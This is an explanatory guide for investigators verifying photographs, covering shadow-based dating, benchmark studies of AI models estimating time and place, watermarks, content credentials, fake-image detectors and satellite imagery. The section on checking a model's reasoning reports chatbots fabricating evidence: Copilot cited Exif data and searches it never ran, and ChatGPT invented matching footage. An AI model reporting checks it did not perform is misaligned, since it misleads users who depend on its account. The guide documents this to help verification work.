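The length of a shadow gives the height of the sun, which depends on the latitude, the date and the hour. An investigator who knows the latitude and has a claimed date can therefore calculate the hour, or find that no hour fits.

The calculation starts with the angle of the sun above the horizon, h:

tan h = object height / shadow length

The object must be upright, the ground must be level, and the whole shadow must be visible. Only the ratio of the object's height to its shadow's length matters, so the height itself can remain unknown. A 2 m post with a 2 m shadow gives tan h = 1, so the sun's elevation h is 45°. Perspective distorts lengths in a photograph, so it is often better to identify the two ends of the shadow and measure the distance between them on a map or satellite image.

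The next formula connects the sun's height to time and place. *A Vector-Algebraic Reconstruction of the Medieval Arab Formula* (2025) derives it from the geometry of a sundial:

sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

Here φ is the latitude. The declination, δ, is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon. It ranges from 23.4° north in late June to 23.4° south in late December and is zero at the equinoxes. H is the hour angle, which grows by 15° for every hour before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest.

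Suppose the post stands at 50° north and the caption says 21 June. Then sin h = 0.707, sin φ · sin δ = 0.305 and cos φ · cos δ = 0.590, so:

cos H = (0.707 − 0.305) / 0.590 ≈ 0.68

That makes H about 47°, or 3 hours and 8 minutes from noon, so the solar time was about 08:50 or 15:10. The shadow's direction shows which is correct, because it points west-north-west in the morning and east-north-east in the afternoon. The compass directions can be worked out if the picture has been geolocated.

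Solar time still has to be converted into clock time. Prague and Kraków both lie near 50° north and share a time zone, but Kraków is further east, so the sun reaches the same position in the sky earlier there. Allowing for summer time, the morning shadow would fall at about 09:55 in Prague and 09:35 in Kraków.

The method is most powerful when it rules out a date. At solar noon the sun's height is 90° − φ + δ, where φ is the latitude and δ is the sun's declination. At 50° north this is 40° + δ, so the sun can reach 45° only when δ is at least 5°, roughly from 2 April to 10 September. The post's shadow is therefore impossible there from about mid-September to the end of March, and a caption that dates the picture to January must be false.

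A date that passes this test may still be wrong. A shadow would have the same length at about 09:40 and 14:20 solar time on both 1 May and 12 August, because the sun follows nearly the same path on those days. Other evidence is needed to choose between the dates. If scaffolding in the picture went up in July, the picture can't have been taken in May.

An investigator could apply the same test to the photograph of the graves in Minab. The town lies at about 27° north, so in early March the noon sun was about 56° above the horizon. An upright object on level ground would have cast a shadow at least two-thirds as long as its height, and a much shorter shadow would contradict the date. Longer shadows would fit early March, but they would also fit early October and certain times on many other days.

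Daylight alone can rule out some combinations of date and hour. Setting h to zero in the sundial formula gives the times of sunrise and sunset. At 50° north on 21 December, the sun rises at about 08:05 solar time and sets at about 15:55, so a picture of a sunlit street there at 17:00 solar time cannot have been taken in December.

Measurement errors matter more at some hours than at others. In the June example, measuring the shadow 10% too long shifts the estimated morning time by about 18 minutes. The method works badly near noon because the sun's height changes by only about 0.6° in the half-hour before it. The shadow's direction is more useful then because it changes quickly. There is no shadow to measure under cloud or at night.

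### How well models judge the hour and season

Vision-language models usually estimate the time from the general look of a scene. The most direct test is *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,455 ground-level photographs from 80 countries and avoids landmarks and legible text. For each photograph, a model had to fill in nine fields: season, month, local time, phase of daylight, continent, country, climate zone, type of environment and coordinates. The researchers also gave the photographs to people, including experts with degrees in geology or geography.

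| Field | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 77.59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking) | 67.89% |
| Month | 48.20% (o4-mini) | 46.06% |
| Season | 65.81% (o4-mini) | 86.56% |
| Phase of daylight, such as morning or sunset | 64.09% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 92.22% |
| Local time within one hour | 33.74% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) | 57.89% |

The scores in the middle column come from more than one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, the best at naming the country, got the time right within an hour for only 22.19% of the photographs. Its coordinates were off by 892.54 km on average. The paper's introduction calls this figure a median, but the results table defines it as a mean. GPT-5-mini's results support the table. Its figure for the same measure is about 1,390 km, which cannot be a median because only 17% of its errors exceeded 1,000 km.

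These models belong to an earlier generation. The newest, GPT-5.2, named the country for 62.00% of the photographs and the time within an hour for 29.35%. Current models may do better, but no comparable test of them exists.

The errors suggest that the models were not working out the sun's position. For night photographs, they tended to guess popular evening times such as 20:30. They also confused sunrise with sunset, and in one case this made the time wrong by about 11 hours, although the location was only slightly off. GPT-5-mini estimated the time to within an hour for fewer than 25% of photographs, whichever kind of clue they contained, including sun and shadows.

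In *What Time Tells Us?*, Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025) trained a model to predict the clock hour when a photograph was taken. It chose the right hour out of 24 for 20.6% of their test images, compared with 14.11% for the best earlier method. Its errors and those of the older methods show a mirror pattern, consistent with confusing a morning hour with the afternoon hour when the sun is equally high. The shadow formula has the same ambiguity, but an investigator can resolve it with a compass direction.

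*GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025), another purpose-built system, estimates time and place together. It learns to convert images, coordinates and times into lists of numbers, so that a photograph's numbers are close to those for the time and place it was taken. To date a new picture, the system compares its numbers with those for a large set of candidate times and picks the closest. Hours and months run in cycles, so the training measures time differences around the cycle, treating 23:00 and 01:00 as two hours apart and December and January as neighbours.

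GT-Loc's estimates were off by an average of 1.40 months and 2.72 hours on outdoor webcams that were not in its training data. Random guessing would be off by an average of 3 months and 6 hours, roughly twice as much. Estimates this accurate can help to separate winter from summer or morning from evening, but they cannot show whether a picture was taken before or after a strike at 10:45. GT-Loc also does not estimate the year, so it would not detect a picture recycled from the same season of an earlier year.

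Giving a general-purpose model a solar calculator should help, but Wasi and colleagues tested models with only the image, so their results don't show how much. The arithmetic should be easy for the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, since those agents wrote their own code to analyse satellite data. The harder part is probably finding an upright object, locating both ends of its shadow and correcting for perspective. Until somebody tests whether models can do this, it makes sense for an investigator to take the measurements and use software for the calculations.

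### Guessing the year

The sun's path is almost the same every year, so the year has to be worked out from objects, fashions and events. *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested 15 models on 370 images spanning more than 120 years. One image shows a rally with humorous signs referring to a member of the Beatles. The signs date it to 1966, which helps identify the place as Union Square in San Francisco, where crowds often gathered in the 1960s. GPT-5.1 missed the clue and got the place wrong.

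Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 0.8762 for the year and 0.8526 for the place. Neither score shows how often the model was exactly right. The year score falls gradually as the guess moves away from the true year, so a near miss gets most of the credit. The place score adds up separate credits for the country, state, city and exact spot. Because the two scales measure different things, the similar scores do not show that models can now date pictures as well as they can locate them.

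*Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the exact year a photograph was taken. It used 1,028 photographs from 1952 to 2025, leaving out any that displayed the year on a sign or banner. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the exact year for 55.58%, with an average error of 1.91 years, and GPT-5.2 for 40.98%, with an average error of 3.62 years. Errors of this size matter in verification, because a model that is two years out could easily assign a 2023 photograph of a flood to a flood in 2025.

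Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models treat black-and-white pictures as old. In 1,200 tests they showed a model two photographs of similar subjects and asked which was older. They then repeated each test with the older picture in greyscale, and again with the newer one in greyscale. The content stayed the same, so a model that relied on it should have given the same answer each time.

GPT-5.2 was right 77.00% of the time when both pictures were in colour. Its score rose to 86.33% when only the older picture was grey and fell to 56.83% when only the newer one was, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With the newer picture in grey, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell less, from 86.25% to 78.75%. The small open model InternVL3.5-8B fell to 24.92%, far below chance, so it was mostly choosing the grey picture as the older one. The effect was smaller for pictures of electronics than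 for those of sport and politics, probably because the look of phones and computers changes quickly. Investigators can remove this misleading difference by converting both pictures to greyscale before asking a model to compare them.

*Chronological Blindness* (Goswami and Deep, 2026) reports the lowest scores, but these are the least relevant to real photographs. Its benchmark, CHRONOSIGHT, has 1,000 items on processes such as rusting, ripening and construction. The tasks include putting pictures in order and estimating the time between two of them. The best of eight open models averaged 0.395, against 0.893 for people. Software drew all the pictures from simple shapes and colours, and some models scored zero on certain tasks because their answers were not in the required format. Goswami and Deep acknowledge that the results do not measure how well models read time from real scenes.

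### Why dates are harder than places

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University also found that AI models missed dates more often than places. This is partly because the buildings, language and road markings that show where a street is stay the same from day to day, so very little in a picture distinguishes one day from the next. The clues that do change are often ambiguous. The light can fit both morning and afternoon, and the foliage both spring and autumn.

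Training data make the problem worse. Photographs often carry the wrong time because nobody set the camera's clock or changed its time zone. When Lin and colleagues removed unsuitable images from an existing collection and corrected its timestamps, training an older method on the cleaned data raised its score from 12.02% to 13.87% on the same test. People also take few photographs between 1 and 5 a.m., and two older methods hardly ever guessed those hours.

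Learning to recognise where a picture was taken may interfere with learning to estimate the time of day. A model identifies countries best if it ignores the lighting, which it needs for estimating the hour. Wasi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on each task separately and found that training on either one slightly lowered its accuracy on the other.

Mistakes about where a picture was taken also lead to mistakes about when. Gemini 2.5 Pro once mistook Marzamemi, in Sicily, for the Lebanese city of Tyre, which is about 3.5° further south and 20° further east. If an investigator used a noon shadow near an equinox to work out the date, the latitude error alone would shift the answer by about nine days, because the sun's declination then changes by roughly 0.4° a day. The longitude error would put the time out by 80 minutes in universal time, enough to make a picture taken after an explosion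 seem to have been taken before it. Confusing the northern and southern hemispheres would reverse the seasons.

Estimating the year depends less on knowing the place. When Li and colleagues gave six models the true location, four of them did worse at dating the picture, whereas giving them the true year helped five of the six with the location. So it is worth including any clue to the year when asking a model for the location. For the hour and season, it is safer to repeat the calculation for every place still under consideration. If the calculations for Marzamemi and Tyre both rule out the caption's date, the investigator can reject that date without knowing which town is in the picture.

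## Telling a generated or altered image from a camera image

An altered photograph can still match its claimed place and date. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, in which somebody submitted a photograph of a shopfront as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. Somebody had used AI to erase two vehicles parked outside. Geolocation would have confirmed the address, and the light could easily have fitted the claimed date. Yu and colleagues ran the original and the edit through 24 detectors and AI models, and none both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

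To identify a generated or altered image, an investigator has to look for signs of the software that made or changed it. Some companies hide a watermark in their generators' output or attach a signed record to the file, and either is strong evidence when it is present. Investigators can try trained detectors and checks of shadows and perspective on any picture, since these don't require the company's cooperation, but the results are much less certain.

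### Watermarks

SynthID is the watermark that Google adds to its AI-generated images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was in more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. After an image is generated, a neural network called an encoder changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern people cannot see. A second network, the decoder, can later score how strongly the pattern is present in an image. The pattern can also hold a short coded message, which is 136 bits long in the version Google offers to partners.

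Cameras do not produce this watermark pattern, so a positive result is strong evidence that the picture went through software that adds it. Chance matches are rare, because Gowal and colleagues set the threshold of the partner version so that about one unmarked picture in 1,000 would trigger it. They put 10,000 watermarked photographs through 30 common changes, such as compression and colour adjustment. The decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the changes varied at random and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. Google ran this test itself and chose the changes, so the figures are weaker evidence about deliberate attempts to remove or forge a watermark. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. One safeguard they suggest against forgery is to store a numerical fingerprint of each generated image, so that a checker can require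 a match as well as a watermark.

SynthID helped fact-checkers expose wartime fakes in 2026, but a positive result does not mean the event was invented, as the "enhanced" photograph of the pilot in Kuwait showed. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A positive result from OpenAI's checking tool means the company's software generated or exported the file. OpenAI warns that the result does not confirm that the content is accurate or in its correct context, or identify who made it. Google's Gemini app is more specific for video, reporting which segments contain the watermark and whether it is in the sound or the picture.

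A missing watermark is much less informative. If OpenAI's tool had found nothing in the photograph of the graves in Minab, the picture could have come from a camera, another company's generator, or an OpenAI model that predates the watermark, or its watermark could have degraded as people shared and edited it. OpenAI's guide for developers lists most of these possibilities under the result "not_detected". The tool finds nothing in almost every image from a camera or an unmarked generator, so an empty result can't help to distinguish between them. At most, it is slight evidence that the picture isn't an unaltered image from a generator known to add the watermark.

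An investigator who tries every company's tool can still miss generated images. EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, surveyed the public checkers from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and each looks for signs of its own company's products. Images from generators that add no mark would go undetected by all four. The tools can also miss their own company's images. In a July 2026 Reuters analysis cited by EBU Spotlight, Meta's checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after a common edit.

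### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or program writes a statement of what made the file, when, and how it has been edited since. The issuer then uses a secret cryptographic key to sign the statement and a digest, which is a short code calculated from the picture's data. A checker recalculates the digest and tests the signature against the issuer's public key. The digest won't match if anyone has changed the picture since the signing, and the signature test will fail if anyone has changed the statement.

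A valid credential shows that a specific issuer made a particular statement about a specific file. An investigator still has to decide whether to trust the issuer, and a validly signed photograph can show a staged scene or have a false caption.

Unlike the other methods, credentials can help show that a picture is real as well as expose a generated one. Camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the standard alongside AI companies. If the photograph of the graves had carried a valid camera credential dated early March, the accusation that AI had made it would have been much easier to answer. A credential can also record that somebody edited a photograph with AI, whereas a watermark gives little detail about what happened to the file.

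Credentials are easily lost. Like Exif data, they are stored alongside the picture rather than in its pixels, so uploading the picture or changing its format can remove them. This is why OpenAI now uses both credentials, which supply detail, and watermarks, which serve as a fallback. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app also looks for both. A missing credential proves no more than a missing watermark, because many cameras never add credentials and a picture from social media has probably lost any it had.

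### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a program that has learned from many labelled examples to separate real pictures from generated ones. It gives each new picture a score, and the user or developer sets a threshold above which a picture counts as fake. The hit rate is the share of fakes the detector catches at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of real pictures it wrongly calls fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real pictures.

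The traces that detectors learn can be very specific. Many generators compose a picture in compressed form, then turn it into pixels with a component called a decoder. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) compressed and decoded pictures and measured how much they changed. A generated picture barely changes when it goes back through the system that produced it, while a real photograph changes more. At a 5% false positive rate, this test caught 94% to 100% of the pictures from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion when Pandey used the matching decoder, but only 7% to 42% with nearly identical versions of the same decoders.

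The traces are also fragile. *INSIGHT* (2025) explains that social networks and messaging services shrink and recompress pictures, which weakens the fine patterns detectors rely on. Pandey trained detectors on one such trace and found that resizing a picture once and resaving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered their hit rates by 19 to 27 percentage points.

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on newer generators and pictures that have been through more processing. Its dataset covers 42 generators, and each generated picture is based on a description of a real one so that detectors can't identify the fakes by their subjects. The dataset also includes second copies of the pictures with one to five changes applied in a row, such as recompression, blur and noise.

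The main measure is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real picture, so guessing would give 0.5. The detector RINE scored 0.973 on GenImage, a 2023 test set of older generators. It scored 0.547 on the hardest part of the new dataset and 0.443 on the processed copies. The best ready-made detector scored 0.550 on those copies. Training on the new dataset helped, but the best result was still only 0.752. These scores cover the open-source generators but not commercial ones such as Google's Nano Banana 2.

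The age of the generator does not fully explain the failures. The retrained detectors caught fakes from some generators they had never seen more easily than fakes from some they had trained on. On one generator, a detector with a good score of about 0.92 caught only 35% of the fakes because its default threshold was too high for those pictures. Detectors also mislabeled more real pictures as fake after processing, so a photograph that has been shared repeatedly is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

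The test by Yu and colleagues comes closest to what a fact-checker faces. They collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly through news outlets and fact-checking sites, and people checked the evidence that AI was involved in each one. They added 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten conventional detectors caught 27.6% of the fakes on average and called 11.6% of the real photographs fake. The table shows some of these detectors alongside AI models that answer in words:

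| System | Type | Fakes caught | Real photographs called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | Conventional detector | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| B-Free | Conventional detector | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| DDA | Conventional detector | 37.7% | 8.5% |
| FakeVLM | Vision-language model trained for forensics | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose model | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | General-purpose model | 57.3% | 3.1% |
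| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% |

FakeVLM has the highest hit rate in the table but is the least useful, because it also rejects half of the real photographs. PE-518's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on fakes and on real pictures, was 95.0% across eight other test sets but 60.6% on this one, so published accuracy figures may not hold on a different test set.

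Such gaps exist partly because some test sets contain accidental clues. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, a well-known collection of pictures from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A detector could sort the images almost perfectly by measuring their width.

Small edits are even harder to detect, because most of the picture did come from a camera. Yu and colleagues tested the 24 systems on 20 edited pictures, including the shopfront, and on their originals. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions as real. A clean result from a detector is therefore very weak evidence against local editing, and finding the original is a much better check.

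Commercial detectors can do better, at least on some material. In *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 false notices, receipts, screenshots and similar documents, and compared them with 450 real ones. Hive caught 75.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the real documents. Two competitors, Sightengine and AI or Not, each caught about 54% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5.6% and 6.7% of the real documents, respectively. People voting by majority caught 63.0% of the fakes but rejected 27.0% of the real documents. Hive's result is impressive, but the test covered only one generator and included no ordinary photographs of events.

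An investigator who uses a detector should give it the earliest and largest copy of the image available. Testing the detector on known real pictures from the same platform also helps, by showing how often it raises a false alarm. Even then, how far a positive result can be trusted depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the pictures being checked.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

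General-purpose models did better than conventional detectors in the test by Yu and colleagues, catching 51.9% of the fakes on average with a false positive rate of 5.6%. One advantage is that they can draw on knowledge of events. Given a generated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3 answered that the sign had survived the wildfire and pointed out irregular letters and flames. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture as real because the lighting and terrain seemed right for a fire.

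Much of the general-purpose models' success came from what surrounded the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the full post and a crop of the picture alone. Cropping lowered the general-purpose models' hit rate by 12.8 points on average and raised the conventional detectors' hit rate by 5 points. In the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the general-purpose models' hit rate fell by 44.8 points. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a post about a train because it showed the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Without the logo, the model accepted the scene as plausible news footage. An investigator can ask a model about the whole post and then about the picture alone. If only the first answer is "fake", the model probably relied on a label or caption that the investigator can check directly.

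A chatbot can fail to recognise videos made by its own company's generator. In *AI Fools Itself*, a January test for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 Sora videos of false claims and asked three chatbots two questions about each one, whether it was real and whether AI had made it. When the videos did not carry Sora's visible logo, ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes along with Sora, failed to identify them as AI-generated in 37 of 40 answers. Grok failed in 38 and Gemini in 31, and all three totals include refusals to answer. With the logo visible, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time, Grok 30% and Gemini never.

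An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. The tests included no real videos, so they cannot measure a false positive rate. They also predate the current models. The Decoder presumes the ChatGPT version tested was GPT-5.2.

Gemini recognised all five images from Google's own Nano Banana Pro after NewsGuard had removed the visible marks. This is weak evidence that Gemini is good at spotting fakes from their appearance, because the sample is tiny and the app may have detected Google's SynthID watermark instead. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) had announced two months earlier that the app could check for SynthID. A user who gets such an answer should find out whether it is based on a detected watermark or on the picture's appearance.

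Models that judge by appearance have little success detecting images made by their own company's generators. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 11.5% of the fake documents that Yang and colleagues made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and called 2.4% of the real ones fake. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% of the fakes and called 4.0% of the real documents fake.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found a similar weakness with the kinds of photograph that people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. They matched 200 real photographs with 1,200 generated ones from six generators. Four models, including two versions of Gemini, never called a real photograph fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Models that answer "real" almost every time will rarely call a real photograph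 fake, so their perfect record on real photographs is less reassuring than it looks. Chatbots in the Tow Center's study did call some real photographs fake.

Tan and colleagues also gave the pictures to 136 members of the public, whose accuracy on the same generator was 48.5%, no better than chance. People tended to make different mistakes from the models, but the four models tended to fail on the same pictures, so asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first.

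Test results may not carry over to the product an investigator uses. When Full Fact reported chatbot errors about AI-generated images and other false claims, Google objected that the test had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the current website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to posts rather than the image or video files. Both objections are reasonable, so anyone who records a chatbot's answer should also note the model, the date and exactly what they submitted.

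### Shadows, perspective and reflections

Physical checks use geometry that applies to every camera. Edges that are parallel in the world, such as the two kerbs of a straight road, must all point to a single vanishing point in a photograph. An investigator can check this by extending the edges with a ruler or drawing software. If the horizontal edges of the windows in a flat wall meet at one point and the wall's roof line misses it, either something is wrong with the picture or the edges are not really parallel.

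Shadows follow a similar rule because light travels in straight lines, a principle *GenShield* (2026) includes in its instructions to an AI model. The investigator draws a line from the tip of each shadow through the tip of the object that cast it. In sunlight, all these lines must meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame. Unlike the shadow calculation for the time of day, this test works on sloping ground and does not need the whole shadow. For a flat mirror or still water, lines joining each object to its reflection must also share a vanishing point.

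A clear violation is evidence that the picture did not come from a single unaltered exposure, but innocent explanations have to be ruled out first. A wide-angle lens can bend straight lines, a second lamp casts a second set of shadows, and a blurred shadow has no exact tip. Passing the test shows only that the measured objects are consistent with one another. The shopfront picture would probably have passed, because removing two vehicles need not change the lines of the building.

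Older guides relied on generators getting such details wrong. *AIGI-Holmes* (2025) treats unnatural shadows and misplaced vanishing points as signs of generation. Some fakes from 2026 still contain such errors, but it is unclear how many. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) uses eight violations, including floating objects and mirrors that reflect the wrong thing, to test whether models notice them, but does not measure how often current generators produce them. People were only guessing on pictures from the strongest generators, which suggests that obvious errors have become rare. Careful measurement might still find errors that the eye misses.

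A model that reports a bad shadow may be reacting to traces of editing rather than to the shadow itself. Removing a shadow with editing software can leave a smooth patch, and moving one can leave a visible edge. A detector trained on such examples might learn to spot these traces and miss a bad shadow in a generated picture that has none.

People and models also see flaws that are not there. In *Defake-o3* (2026), experts reviewed the reasons AI models gave for calling pictures fake. They rejected claims about "deformed" hands that looked normal for the camera angle, and about text on a box that would have been unreadable in a real photograph at that resolution. The same reasoning would have cleared Saeed Ismail, whose blanket had garbled English on it. If a flaw could also come from compression, distance or a badly made object, it is not evidence of AI.

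### Satellite images

Few people know what a real satellite image should look like, so checking the scale is a good first step. The sharpest commercial satellites record about 30 cm of ground in each pixel, while the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites record 10 m. A car 4.5 m long is about 15 pixels long at 30 cm and less than half a pixel at 10 m. A supposed Sentinel-2 image that shows individual cars is false or wrongly attributed.

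The same arithmetic applies to fire and smoke. If an image 1,000 pixels wide covers 200 km, a flame 20 pixels high would be 4 km tall. DW's *Fact check* (2026) rejected a supposed view of burning oil fields in Qatar partly because the fire and smoke did not look as they would from orbit at that scale. In another image, of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery, the plumes were nearly identical and all at the same stage, which suggested that somebody had copied one plume several times. The oil tanks were real and matched Google Earth. Such a match confirms the place but not the damage, because many fakes start from a real satellite image.

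The next check is whether the named supplier released the image. The Ras Laffan picture came from an account on X with the name and logo of MizarVision, a satellite intelligence company in Shanghai. The real company publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that accounts in its name on X were impostors. An investigator should look for the image on the supplier's own channels and ask which satellite recorded it, and on what date and at what time. A familiar map interface doesn't prove where an image came from either. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions made with it had spread.

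The most powerful check is to compare the image with one of the same place on the same day from another satellite provider. Buildings, craters and burned ground should look the same in both. Smoke and vehicles may differ, because the satellites pass at different times. If there is no other image from that day, the closest ones before and after can still show whether a building was standing.

In March 2026 the Tehran Times posted two images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. DW found that the first was a Google Earth image from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position, and that it showed a U.S. naval base in Bahrain. The second image was false; buildings had changed shape and architectural lines were inconsistent. Iran had attacked that base, however, and genuine images from the suppliers Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage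 there.

The reference image can be altered too. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military facility near St Petersburg that was hidden under repeated squares of forest on the Russian service Yandex Maps. Images from other providers showed the buildings. Even a purchased image may be unreliable. In 2013 a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands and found that trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area. Comparing images from two providers is safer than trusting one, if the two did not get their images from the same source.

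Independent satellite images can be hard to get during a war, when they are most needed. During the Iran war, many commercial suppliers restricted public access to sharp images to prevent their use for targeting. Free Sentinel-2 images can still show a large burned area or a missing warehouse, but at 10 m per pixel they are too coarse to show whether a single radar was damaged.

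## Checking a model's reasoning and reaching a verdict

A chatbot can report the results of checks that it never ran. In a 2025 test that Columbia Journalism Review published, Microsoft's Copilot received a screenshot of a press photograph taken after an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. As confirmation, it cited Exif data, searches on three reverse image search engines, an analysis with Bellingcat's shadow tool and a search of U.S. copyright records. The screenshot contained no Exif data. Such an answer is dangerous because it lists the checks a careful investigator would want.

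### Seven chatbots and ten press photographs

The Copilot report came from the Tow Center's study of how well chatbots do basic fact-checking. The researchers gave ten photographs by agency photojournalists to seven models: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked whether each photograph was real, who took it, and where and when. News outlets had published all ten, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

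Only 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 got all three right just over a quarter of the time. If each of the seven models received the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six models almost never succeeded.

Most of the models seemed to describe the picture in words and search for those words, which is much less precise than matching the image itself. "Partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" could describe a house in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake or a shelled flat in Kharkiv, and o4-mini-high confused the two. Perplexity correctly identified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia from a license plate, the buildings and the muddy water. Grok found many of the same clues but gave more weight to a T-shirt reading "Venice Beach", and answered that the picture showed floods in Venice, Italy.

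Every model labeled at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high labeled six that way. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, giving as its reason that a thorough search had not found it in any reputable outlet. Some verdicts also changed when the researchers submitted a screenshot instead of the downloaded file. Because the study used only real photographs, it measures false alarms but not how many fakes the models would have missed.

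OpenAI has since replaced both ChatGPT models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a successor in March, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares an even newer model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Tow Center's percentages therefore should not be applied to current products.

The closest thing to a 2026 repeat is a trial by Full Fact. From February, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims Full Fact was checking, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact did not report how many questions the models answered correctly, so the trial gives no error rate. But it shows that newer models still invented evidence. When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv and said the video matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024.

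### Explanations that do not come from the picture

A model can also name the right place for the wrong reasons. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collects 800 explanations of 500 Street View scenes from three elite GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among them. In a typical explanation, the player names a visible clue, such as a short roadside post with a black cap, says where such posts occur, and uses that to narrow down the location.

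The researchers then asked AI models to explain their own guesses and used a small language model as a judge. The judge took each statement in a model's explanation and scored it from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched anything in the expert's. The average of those scores is the precision, P. Repeating this in the other direction, to see how much of the expert's explanation appeared in the model's, gives the recall, R. A statement about vegetation earned nothing if the expert had mentioned only roads, and neither did simply naming the same country. The final score combines the two:

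F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A paraphrase of the expert's explanation scored 97.93, and an expert explanation of a different scene scored 1.90. For a more demanding baseline, the researchers gave a language model the city and country but not the picture, and had it make up an explanation.

| Who wrote the explanation | Average F1 | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 56.69 | 90.0% to 97.3% |
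| GPT-4.1 | 43.74 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.42 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.31 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.19 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (small, open) | 29.09 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (small, open) | 24.00 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (small, open) | 22.41 | 64.4% |
| Language model without the picture | 18.13 | told the answer |

The Gemini models named the right country about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but their explanations were much further from the experts'. GPT-4.1 had the best explanations and the worst country accuracy of the large models, so skill at one is a poor guide to skill at the other. The small open models scored only 4 to 11 points above the explanation made up without the picture. They often named the right country, so they must have been getting something from the pictures, but their explanations included little of it.

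These scores measure agreement with an expert, which is not quite the same as being correct. The judge never saw the picture, so a model got no credit for a genuine clue that the expert had left out. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with those of human graders (0.69). The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have.

The individual mistakes are more useful to an investigator. Talreja and colleagues found that models tended to jump to a location and then look for reasons to support it. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a rural Indian scene in Egypt and described a distant factory as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi. Models also sometimes cited true but useless details, such as a blue sky with white clouds, and overlooked small ones that the experts relied on, including distant snow poles and the striped ends of a bridge. An investigator should find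 each clue from a model's answer in the picture, then ask how many other countries have the same thing.

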